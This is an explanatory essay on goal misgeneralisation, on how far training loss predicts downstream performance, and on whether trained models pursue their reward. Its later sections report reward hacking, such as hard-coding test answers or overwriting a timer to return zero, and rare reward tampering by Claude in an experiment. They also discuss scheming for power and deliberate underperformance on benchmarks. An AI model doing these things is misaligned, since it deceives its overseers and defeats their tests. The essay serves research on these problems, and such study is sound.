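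An agent can fail when its target location changes, even if it isn't pursuing a wrong goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose whole policy can be read as a decision tree. In training, the target was always in the top right corner. When the target or the lava around it moved, the agent got stuck. The work presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition it is closer to a failure of capability.

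### When the cheese never moves

When α = 0, the cheese is in the corner in every training episode. The corner policy and the cheese policy then earn the same return from every starting square, so an agent following either one has zero regret.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports this experiment in 13 by 13 mazes where each square had a 25% chance of being a wall. After ordinary training with α = 0, the agents scored well when the cheese was in the corner, but when it was elsewhere they mostly went to the corner and missed it.

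Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored the agents on a reward they had never been trained on, 1 point for reaching the corner. The agents scored highly even when the cheese was somewhere else. They could still navigate, and getting round walls sometimes requires moving right or down. A missing skill therefore explains their behaviour much less well than it explains the corner policy in the empty grid. "Go to the corner" describes their behavioural objective well, though the agents may not represent that objective.

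An excellent training score cannot show which of the two goals the agent has learned, as with Hubinger and colleagues' red doors. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves this more generally for training processes that may return any capable agent that behaves optimally in training.

### CoinRun

The mazes are based on experiments by Langosco and colleagues, who first demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end in training but was placed randomly in the test levels.

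The agent generally ignored the moved coin and ran to the end of the level. Training on a great variety of levels had made it skilled at avoiding obstacles but had not made it pursue the coin. For that, the training levels also had to vary the coin's position. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of them, agents were much more likely to pursue it. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it.

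In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did, although the training reward favoured neither.

They are careful to say that none of this demonstrates mesa-optimisation.

### How often must the goals conflict?

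Abdel Sadek and colleagues divide levels into two kinds. In a non-distinguishing level, such as a maze with the cheese in the corner, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing levels, meaning that some policy that is optimal for the proxy does clearly worse on the true goal.

A few distinguishing levels may not be enough, because rare levels have little effect on the average return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues only the proxy has an average regret of at most α. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible average return, it can stop at the proxy-pursuing policy whenever α ≤ ε. With α = 0.001, for example, the policy would have an average regret of at most 0.001 but could still fail in almost every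 maze after deployment.

This proves only that such a result is possible, but it was common in the experiments. With ordinary training, agents in the cheese-in-the-corner mazes misgeneralised until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In a second environment, where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. That figure also depended on the agent's input, which contained six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, agents were fairly reliable even with very few distinguishing levels.

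More training helped a little. When 0.1% of the levels in the dish environment were distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. With smaller fractions, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough.

The method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose replaces average regret with worst-case regret. The agent tries to minimise

max over levels θ of G(π, θ)

where G(π, θ) is the regret of policy π on level θ. An adversary, which is another part of the training program, looks for levels on which the current agent has high regret and gives it more of those. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is outside the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the agent's behaviour changes. In theory, if the worst-case regret is at most ε, the average regret on any mixture of the available levels is also at most ε, so the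 agent cannot do badly by pursuing a proxy.

Adversaries used in practice are less thorough than those in theory. One method stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them, and another also makes edited copies of them. In the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, both methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the editing method had exact values for the best possible return, it worked well in all three environments tested, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000.

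Without exact values, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the third environment, where the agent collects keys to open chests. The program estimated the best possible return from the highest return any attempt had achieved. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance, and the program probably underestimated its regret on those levels.

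With α = 0, the editing method worked only if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. The adversary doesn't need a description of the proxy goal, but it does need access to levels where the two goals conflict, and a correct reward in those levels.

### New goals can join old ones

An agent that clearly learns to pursue something new may still keep its earlier preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Twelve learned to seek one object, such as a blue diamond. The other 96 learned to seek one object over 3 million steps, then trained on a second for another 3 million. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

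The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, predicted which object the agent would prefer in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The scores also showed that preferences from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, and had gained a preference for crosses. If the two training objects shared a feature, such as being red, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned much less about the new shape.

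The reward in the second stage could not have shown this. Each of those mazes contained only the new object, so a lasting preference for blue diamonds would never have lowered the agent's reward. A researcher who saw the agent's return rise sharply could conclude that it had learned to reach crosses, but not that it had stopped seeking diamonds.

The evidence comes from one type of network and one training algorithm, with one run for each sequence of objects. In these agents, shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. Which feature an agent learns to follow seems to depend on the details of the network and its input.

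### When a drop can separate two goals

A fall in regret can distinguish two goals only if the goals conflict in some situations in the training data. The size of the fall then depends on how common those situations are.

In the empty grid, the corner policy misses the cheese in 10,285 of the 14,520 states. With γ = 0.98, its average return is therefore about 0.62α lower than that of the cheese policy. When the mouse switches from one to the other, its regret falls by this amount:

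| α | Fall in regret |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| 0 | 0 |

The change in behaviour is the same in every row. With α = 0.6, nobody could miss the drop. With α = 0.001, it would probably be lost in the noise of any curve estimated from a sample of episodes. (With so little to gain, training might also never make the switch.)

Elliott and colleagues demonstrated the bottom row in a different way. They trained mice with a mixture of cheese positions, but measured regret only in states with the cheese in the corner. The corner and cheese policies both had zero regret in these states, so the regret curve did not drop at the switch between them. The LLC curve for the same states often had a spike or a sharp bend at the switch. These estimates were much noisier and varied more between runs, but they suggest that the shape of the regret surface can reflect a change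 that does not affect the regret itself.

Agents can also learn from conflicts between goals without receiving a reward. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent kept learning in levels where the coin was in a new place, with no reward information from those levels, and came to pursue the coin. A plot of the rewards it received could not have shown that change.

A drop in loss in situations where goals conflict rules out only the goals that fail there. In ordinary CoinRun training, "go to the coin", "move right" and "go to the end wall" all earn the same return. Moving the coin to a random place separates the first goal from the other two, but those two still lead to the same behaviour. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

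The training algorithm also produced a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the network that chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and whether the coin was there made no significant difference. The two networks had learned different proxies for the coin from the same rewards.

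## How far does a model's loss predict its behaviour on other tasks?

Developers train language models to have a low loss on text, but they want models that can answer questions, write code and solve problems. They measure these abilities on downstream tasks, which a model is tested or fine-tuned on after pretraining. Some studies find that loss closely predicts performance on these tasks, while others find that it often doesn't. The results differ mostly because the studies hold different things constant across the models they compare.

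### Same data, same loss

The best evidence for a close link comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025). They used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what affects the relation between a model's loss on ordinary text and its loss on tasks. They measured task loss by giving a model a question from a benchmark (a standard test) and computing its loss on the correct answer only.

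For each training set-up, they plotted task loss against text loss, with one point per checkpoint. The points fell close to a smooth curve of the form

L_task ≈ K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

where the two E terms are estimates of the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach, and K and κ are fitted to the points. They then changed one feature of the set-up, trained new models from scratch, and checked whether the new points fell on the old curve. If they did, models with the same text loss had about the same task loss despite the change.

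Model size, context length and the optimiser's settings made almost no difference, and the tokenizer made only a little. Even the architecture hardly mattered. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba has no attention heads and carries a running summary of the text forward instead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models of both kinds, with about 420 million parameters each, on roughly 8 billion tokens from each of three collections of text. On the text it was trained on, each Llama had the same loss as its Mamba counterpart to two decimal places. Their other losses were:

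| Training text | Model | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

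(FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, C4 of general web pages, and The Pile of text from many sources. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects.)

Models trained on the same text have similar, though not identical, task losses. Models trained on different text can differ more. The four models trained on The Pile or C4 have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, which none of them was trained on, but the C4 models are better at HellaSwag and worse at MMLU, where their loss is at least 0.5 higher.

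Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this regularity the perplexity-capability correspondence in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They checked it on two versions of the transformer that normalise their internal values in different places. When they plotted accuracy on several tasks against loss, the points for both versions followed a single trend. They too warn that the correspondence breaks when the training data change.

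### How often is the trend predictable?

Two models with the same loss can perform alike even if nobody can predict how performance will change as the loss falls. Suppose every model's accuracy on some task follows the same U-shaped curve as its loss decreases, first falling and then rising. A developer who knew the whole curve could read a model's accuracy from its loss, but one who had seen only the first half would wrongly predict that accuracy would keep falling.

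Developers need the second kind of prediction, because they want to forecast a large model's performance from experiments on small ones. The usual method assumes a simple formula, for example that accuracy changes in a straight line with the exponential of the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 of them (39%) fitted such a formula closely. They sorted the other 28 into five types:

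- *Inverse*: performance gets worse as the loss falls.
- *Nonmonotonic*: performance changes direction.
- *Noisy*: performance tends to improve, but with too much scatter to forecast well.
- *Trendless*: performance shows no clear relation to loss.
- *Breakthrough*: performance hardly changes at first and then rises steeply.

The choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between models. When researchers measured loss on C4, models trained on the RedPajama collection looked better than models trained on C4 at CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When they measured loss on programming code instead, the C4 models looked better, although the models and their answers were the same.

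The 39% figure isn't a general rate, because some of the irregularity comes from how researchers set up the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared the results on ten of the tasks with another group's results and found that some trends changed type. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first study, which offered fewer answer choices per question, but followed a clean trend in the second. BoolQ looked trendless in the second study, but only because its models covered a narrow range of losses.

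In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to improve forecasts of accuracy on 66 tasks by replacing the usual formula with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 training runs. For a new run, the network receives the accuracies from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens. Its forecasts for the rest of the run were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 points for a standard S-shaped formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the true average loss at each later checkpoint.

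Most of this improvement came from the model's past accuracies on the task, which were more useful than its loss for forecasting its score. A version of the network that received only past accuracies achieved about 90% of the improvement. The token probabilities supplied the remaining 10%, probably because averages hide differences between tokens. Adding the average loss to the past accuracies did not help.

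### Why a score can jump while the loss falls smoothly

Researchers call an ability emergent if it is absent in small models and appears suddenly in larger ones. The sudden appearance can be an effect of the scoring. Consider a test on which every question has two possible answers, and a model gets a point if it gives the correct one a probability above 0.5. Suppose the model is equally sure on every question, and its loss on the correct answers falls steadily:

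| Loss on the correct answer | Probability of the correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.50 (just under) | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 100% |

The probability rises by about 0.05 at each step, but the score goes from zero to perfect in a single step. Real questions differ in difficulty, so a model usually passes the threshold on some earlier than on others, and the score rises more gradually.

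A score can also rise steeply as loss falls if a model has to get many tokens right in a row. If an answer has ten tokens and the loss on each is L, the probability of producing the whole answer is e^(−10L). That is 0.7% at a loss of 0.5, 5% at 0.3, 37% at 0.1 and 90% at 0.01. Someone who tested only models with losses above 0.3 would see almost no ability.

A model's loss can also improve without improving its score. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' Mamba models never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, yet their loss on its correct answers followed the usual curve. This is probably because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while a multiple-choice score depends on how that probability compares with those of the other answers. As a model gets better at predicting the language of science questions, it can make all the answers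 more probable without getting better at picking the correct one.

These effects don't explain every jump. Lourie and colleagues (2025) cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues showing that a different metric can sometimes remove the appearance of emergence, and work by Zhao and colleagues in which breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". Lourie and colleagues (2026) also cite work finding that carefully chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it. The sudden drops in loss in BERT and in Naidu and colleagues' algorithmic tasks did not depend on a scoring threshold. To check whether the scoring rule alone explains a jump, a researcher can plot the probability of the correct answer next to the score. If the probability also jumps, the scoring rule cannot be the whole explanation.

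### Equal loss, different abilities

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues tried to produce models with equal loss but different abilities. They generated artificial text from known rules so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. They then trained models to near that loss and tested them on other tasks, usually by fitting a simple classifier to the models' internal features.

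They found three ways to change this performance without much change in the loss. When they kept training after the loss had levelled off, accuracy on the other tasks continued to rise. Larger models had better features than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the type of text. The training algorithm mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained one model with an extra objective, designed to damage its features while preserving its loss. They compared it with an ordinary model and with an imaginary "lookup table", whose only features are the exactly correct probabilities for the hidden word. The tasks were to identify grammatical categories at two places in a sentence's structure:

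| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the damaging objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss and the worst features.

Liu and colleagues explain the differences by flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the parameters move. Flatness depends on the steepness of the bowl, which the LLC does not measure. Text is never fully predictable, so even at the lowest average loss, each new batch pushes the parameters in a slightly different direction. They proved that, for very small learning rates and under some assumptions about the loss surface, these random pushes gradually move a model towards the flatter of the places with equally low loss. The loss was more than twice as steep around the model with the damaging objective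 as around the ordinary model.

They also worked out an example where the flattest solution can be identified exactly. Each sentence is a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, one of which is hidden. A network can find the hidden bracket by counting whether more opening or closing brackets remain. Another network can get the same answers by combining many random features. Both have zero loss, but the network that counts brackets is the flattest solution. With a new output layer fitted to only ten examples, it has a better than 99.9% chance of also counting correctly in strings where the brackets don't balance.

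Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols. One small model was trained for four passes over 42.4 billion tokens, and its loss kept falling, even on the molecules in the downstream tests. But on 26 of 36 tasks, checkpoints with a lower loss tended to have features that were worse for predicting the molecules' properties. Neither flatness nor a measure based on gradients reliably predicted downstream performance.

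### Minima that lie close together

Liu and colleagues used artificial text and models near the lowest possible loss. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in ordinary pretraining. They note that pretraining loss is an average over many sources, such as web pages, mathematics and code. Each source has its own minimum, the parameter setting near the model's own where the loss on that source is lowest. Two models can have the same average loss even if these minima are close together for one model and far apart for the other.

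In a simplified setting, where every source's loss is a bowl of the same steepness a, they proved that the expected loss on a new task is

pretraining loss + (a/K) σ²

Here K is the number of sources and σ² is the expected squared distance of their minima from the centre. With a = 0.1 and ten sources, a σ² of 4 adds 0.04 to the loss on a new task, and a σ² of 1 adds 0.01. The proof assumes that the new task comes from the same population as the sources, so it doesn't cover completely new kinds of task.

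Nobody can compute all these minima during training, so Nexus works towards the same goal indirectly. An ordinary optimiser computes the gradients for several batches at one point and adds them up. Nexus instead takes a small step after each batch and computes the next batch's gradient from the new position. It then passes the total movement to the ordinary optimiser. On average, this favours places where the gradients for different batches point in similar directions, which is a sign that their minima are close.

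With a model of 3 billion parameters, the results were:

| | Ordinary training | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 43.0% | 47.0% |
| MMLU | 47.8% | 48.9% |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 32.8% | 29.6% |
| Average of eight tests | 37.1% | 40.3% |

For comparison, switching to another optimiser, Muon, lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 but raised the average score by only 2.3 points. The gains from Nexus were uneven. Accuracy on GPQA fell, although the loss on its correct answers improved slightly. In a smaller model, GPQA accuracy rose by 5.4 points. Changes of a few points on one test are therefore weak evidence, but the gain on GSM8K was much larger.

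The loss on GSM8K answers fell only from 1.259 to 1.227 while accuracy rose by 15 points. A difference that small would be hard to see on the plots that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used. Their matched Mamba and Llama models differed by 0.16 in average task loss, five times as much, when trained on FineWeb-Edu. Two models can therefore count as closely matched in loss and still solve very different numbers of problems.

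### Lower loss, worse after fine-tuning

Further training can reverse the ranking of two models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, and about as good as a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

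To find the cause, they trained smaller models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Early on, extra pretraining improved a model faster than it made the model fragile, so models with more pretraining were still better after the noise was added. Beyond some point, the growing fragility outweighed the improvement. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

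Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a formula for this fragility. If the parameters start near a minimum and fine-tuning moves them a short distance d, the pretraining loss rises by about

½ × d² × κ

where κ is how sharply the loss curves in the direction of movement. Suppose two models have the same pretraining loss and fine-tuning moves each by 0.2. With κ = 4 the loss rises by 0.08, and with κ = 20 it rises by 0.4. Nothing in the original loss distinguishes them.

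Watts and colleagues then trained models to reach parameters around which the loss is flatter. At each step, their method moves the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. Among models with 60 million parameters and the same pretraining loss, those trained this way forgot less when fine-tuned. When the researchers matched the amount of pretraining and fine-tuned the models to do equally well on computer code, the pretraining loss rose by 0.1 with this method and by 0.5 with ordinary training. Applying the method briefly at the end of pretraining to OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

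The fragility may come largely from the learning rate, which engineers usually lower towards the end of pretraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that smaller steps let a model settle in steeper places. Watts and colleagues' results agree with this. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but lowering it over only the last 5% gave models that kept more of their abilities after fine-tuning. The final rate can't be the whole story, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, and those with longer pretraining were still more fragile. (Longer runs do spend more steps at a low rate.)

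The learning rate during fine-tuning also matters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each. When they compared versions of a model at the same fine-tuning loss, those trained with a higher learning rate did worse on general tasks, and their internal features had moved further from the original model's.

Springer and colleagues did not see overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning on images and text, the small model's checkpoints with the most pretraining were worse than earlier checkpoints at some general tasks, but not at the task they were fine-tuned for.

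### Low perplexity with a wrong answer

Loss can mislead even when researchers measure it on the same inputs as the task. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove this in three steps for a simple task in which a transformer has to copy a string of zeros and ones.

1. Suppose the model copies some very long string correctly and confidently, for example a string of zeros.
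2. Change one bit of the input. For a broad class of transformers, a single change in a long enough input hardly affects the output probabilities. The model therefore still produces the original string, and gets the changed bit wrong.
3. Average the loss over the whole string. Only one bit has a high loss, and its share of the average shrinks as the string gets longer.

If the string has 1,000 bits and the model gives the changed bit a probability of 0.001, the loss on that bit is 6.9 nats, which adds only 0.007 to the average. The perplexity is then about 1.007, which is almost perfect even though the copy is wrong. Veličković and colleagues also prove that if the loss on the original string goes to zero as the strings get longer, so does the gradient on the changed string, which means training does almost nothing to correct the mistake. They saw the predicted pattern in Gemma 3 4B, a Google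 language model, although its results were noisier because it sometimes predicted that the copy would end early.

Averaging over long strings isn't the only problem. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and gives its chosen answer the same probability c every time. Its loss is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model with a lower loss can be less accurate. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives its choice a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time and gives its choice a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.70, because each of its mistakes adds much more to the loss.

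Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, checkpoints with a lower loss were nearly always more accurate (the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94). On 128-bit strings, checkpoints with a higher loss tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses.

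### What the studies hold fixed

In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, models with equal loss had similar task loss. These models shared their training data, were trained with standard methods, and were tested without further training. Nearly all the counterexamples change at least one of these conditions. The models trained on C4 and RedPajama differ in their data. Nexus and the damaging objective change the training method, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that unusual methods might break the pattern. Springer and colleagues change the models after pretraining.

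A model's loss predicts its performance on other tasks much better when the model is used without further training. Answering a question is then still a matter of predicting text, often of a kind that occurs in the training data, so two models that make similar predictions will do similarly well. The results of fine-tuning, and of classifiers fitted to internal features, depend on how a model arrives at its predictions, which the loss doesn't determine.

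This also helps explain an apparent conflict over model size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that size did not matter at equal loss, while Liu and colleagues found that it did. The first group measured predictions on ordinary text, where the loss was far from its lowest possible value. The second examined internal features when the loss was very close to that limit, where the features can still change even though the loss hardly can.

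Loss therefore tends to predict behaviour on other tasks when language models are trained in the usual way, but no theorem guarantees it. The prediction is most reliable for broad averages. McCoy, Min and Linzen's copies of BERT were trained on the same data with the same method, yet they differed widely on one kind of question.

### Why a perfect forecast would not identify a goal

Even if someone solved all these problems and could predict every benchmark score from a loss curve, the scores would still measure competence, meaning how well a model does a task it is given. The same skill can serve many goals. A model that aims to give true answers and one that aims to please a grader would both try to solve a GSM8K problem correctly, and if they were equally good at mathematics, they would get the same score.

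The CoinRun agents combined a general skill with an unexpected goal. They would have scored equally high on a test of avoiding obstacles whether they were heading for the coin or the end wall.

A benchmark that included situations where different goals lead to different answers would provide evidence about a model's goals, but a researcher would have to design it with particular goals in mind. Its scores would also be hard to predict from loss, because goals that are difficult to tell apart rarely or never conflict in the training data. Training on more of the same data could make the model better at pursuing any of these goals without changing which one it pursues.

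None of the downstream prediction studies above tested for goals in this way. The questions in their benchmarks mostly have one correct answer, which suits measuring skill. Even that measurement assumes that the model is trying to answer correctly. A model trying to look less capable than it is could get questions wrong on purpose, which would make its score a poor guide to its skill as well as its goals.

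## Do trained models pursue the loss or reward they were trained on?

Benchmark scores do not identify a model's goal, and the training objective may not either. It is natural to guess that a trained model pursues the loss or reward its engineers chose, because training uses an enormous amount of compute to improve that loss or reward. If that guess is right, a falling loss curve shows the model getting better at pursuing its goal.

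The dispute over this guess is mostly about reinforcement learning. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can do only one. The definition is behavioural, so such an agent need not represent reward internally. Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce reward optimisers.

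### How reward changes a network

His argument covers policy-gradient methods, a family of training algorithms that includes REINFORCE and PPO. In the simplest version, each action changes the parameters w by

Δw = η × G × ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here η is the step size and G is the return that followed the action. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that increases the probability of action a in situation s. The return determines how far the parameters move, but the network does not normally receive it as an input.

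Suppose a cleaning robot has a single parameter w and puts a piece of trash in the bin with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If success has a return of 1, each success raises w by η(1 − p), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, this increase is 0.05 when p is 0.5, but only 0.001 when p is 0.99. Training therefore almost stops changing the robot once it bins trash reliably, whatever its reason for doing so.

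In Turner's account, reward shapes the computations that choose actions. While the robot is binning trash, its network is probably processing things like where the trash is and how to grip it, so training builds on those computations. It would strengthen thoughts about reward only if such thoughts were already helping to choose actions. (Turner first wrote that reward always strengthens the computations that came before it. He later corrected this, because policy-gradient updates do not always work that way.)

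Now suppose a person rewards the robot by pressing a button, and the robot eventually works this out. Turner questions whether it would seize the button. Its existing drives concern trash, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead, so a robot that wants clean floors has a reason to leave the button alone.

One objection is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these proofs rely on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action at least once. An agent that did this would soon destroy itself, so a real agent may never discover that seizing the button brings reward.

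Training selects for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching the door in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes or reaching something red, just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. This answers another objection, that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner also makes Hubinger and colleagues' analogy with evolution.

These replies show that an agent can get high reward without desiring it, but they don't show that the desire is unlikely. Turner argued that it is unlikely because an agent would acquire drives about trash before it knew anything about reward. He also noted two possible exceptions. If training covers many tasks, each task strengthens its own drives, but all of them could strengthen a drive towards reward. Starting from a pretrained language model would also affect his argument in ways he had not yet analysed.

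In another essay, Turner separates four things that people mean by "loss":

- the physical computation that produces a number during training
- the mathematical function that this computation implements
- a goal that the function supposedly expresses
- something that an agent cares about keeping low

He recommends dropping the idea that a loss function expresses a goal, and asking instead what the function trains a network to do. He also thinks that "caring about low loss" needs clarification, because it could mean caring about the number in a particular part of the computer's memory or about making accurate predictions.

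### Models that already know about reward

In December 2025, Turner returned to the question because many people thought that reward hacking had refuted his claim. A model that reward hacks might be asked to write a function and instead hard-code the answers to the tests. Turner calls this specification gaming, meaning that the model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well. His claim was about models valuing the reward signal itself, and a model can game a specification without valuing reward.

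As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead the company's model Claude, step by step, towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. This counts against a strong desire for reward in that model, since tampering was possible and would have increased its reward. But tampering is only one way to pursue reward. A model could also choose each ordinary action by predicting which will score best, and Turner acknowledges that nobody has a reliable test for that.

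A model's written reasoning is also inconclusive. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may mean only that it wants to do the task well. It may be imitating stories about AI, or it may want reward as a means to another goal. It may also value reward for its own sake, and only that reading would contradict Turner.

Turner no longer endorses his argument from timing and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can be present from the start and training can strengthen them. He adds that a model may act out a learned stereotype that smart AIs seek reward, and that developers could probably instil the goal on purpose.

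He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. To prove him wrong, a model would have to choose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. This standard is demanding, because a model that always thought about its score but only found unintended solutions to its tasks would not meet it.

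Some people who replied to Turner defend a weaker claim, that a model such as OpenAI's 2025 model o3 has something like a desire to solve the task and will try new tricks that training never specifically rewarded. They think the model's version of "the task" is closer to what the grader measures than to what the user intended, and can include interfering with test code. They also accept that o3 probably wouldn't take over its reward signal if it could, and that this drive may operate only in some kinds of coding work.

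Another reply is that the distinction between specification gaming and tampering may not always be clear. One model, told to make a function run faster, overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. If the timer is part of the reward function, this was tampering. If the timer only supplies information to the reward function, as a camera might, the model falsified the input without changing the reward function itself. The model's action is the same in either case, so the example provides little evidence about its objective.

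### Different motivations, the same score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats the dispute as one about which motivations training favours. In their terms, a cognitive pattern is any computation that influences a model's actions, and a motivation is a cognitive pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. Training selects a pattern if it increases the pattern's influence on behaviour.

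To predict which patterns will have influence after deployment, they draw a causal graph. For a coding model, a simplified version is:

actions → tests passed and grader's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

The method is to work out what a pattern would make the model do, then trace whether those actions increase the pattern's influence. Suppose a model is motivated to raise the reward number recorded in a log file. If it edits the file, the motivation doesn't gain influence, because training doesn't use the file. If passing tests is the best way to raise the number, the motivation does gain influence. How well such a motivation survives therefore depends on what the model is able to do.

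Say a task has ten tests, each worth a point, but one test is wrong and rejects correct code. A grading model adds up to five points for presentation. A model that only wants to write correct, well-presented code gets 14. Three other kinds of model can get the full 15:

| Motivation | Aim | Why it gets full marks | Likely behaviour after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high score | The score is what it wants. | It may keep acting as if something were grading it. |
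| Scheming | A long-term goal, such as power | A high score helps it keep its influence. | It tries to gain power when it can do so safely. |
| Mixture of narrower drives | Passing every test and pleasing the grader | Together, these drives earn every point. | It depends on the drives. |

The reward curves of all three could level off at 15. They might reach that level at different times, but a model's skill also affects its speed, so we couldn't infer its motivation from the timing.

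If the reward is flawed, a late improvement can mean the model has moved away from what the developers wanted. Suppose a model's reward has been flat at 14 and suddenly rises to 15, which brings its regret to zero. The reward rose because the model started to write incorrect code whenever a test is wrong.

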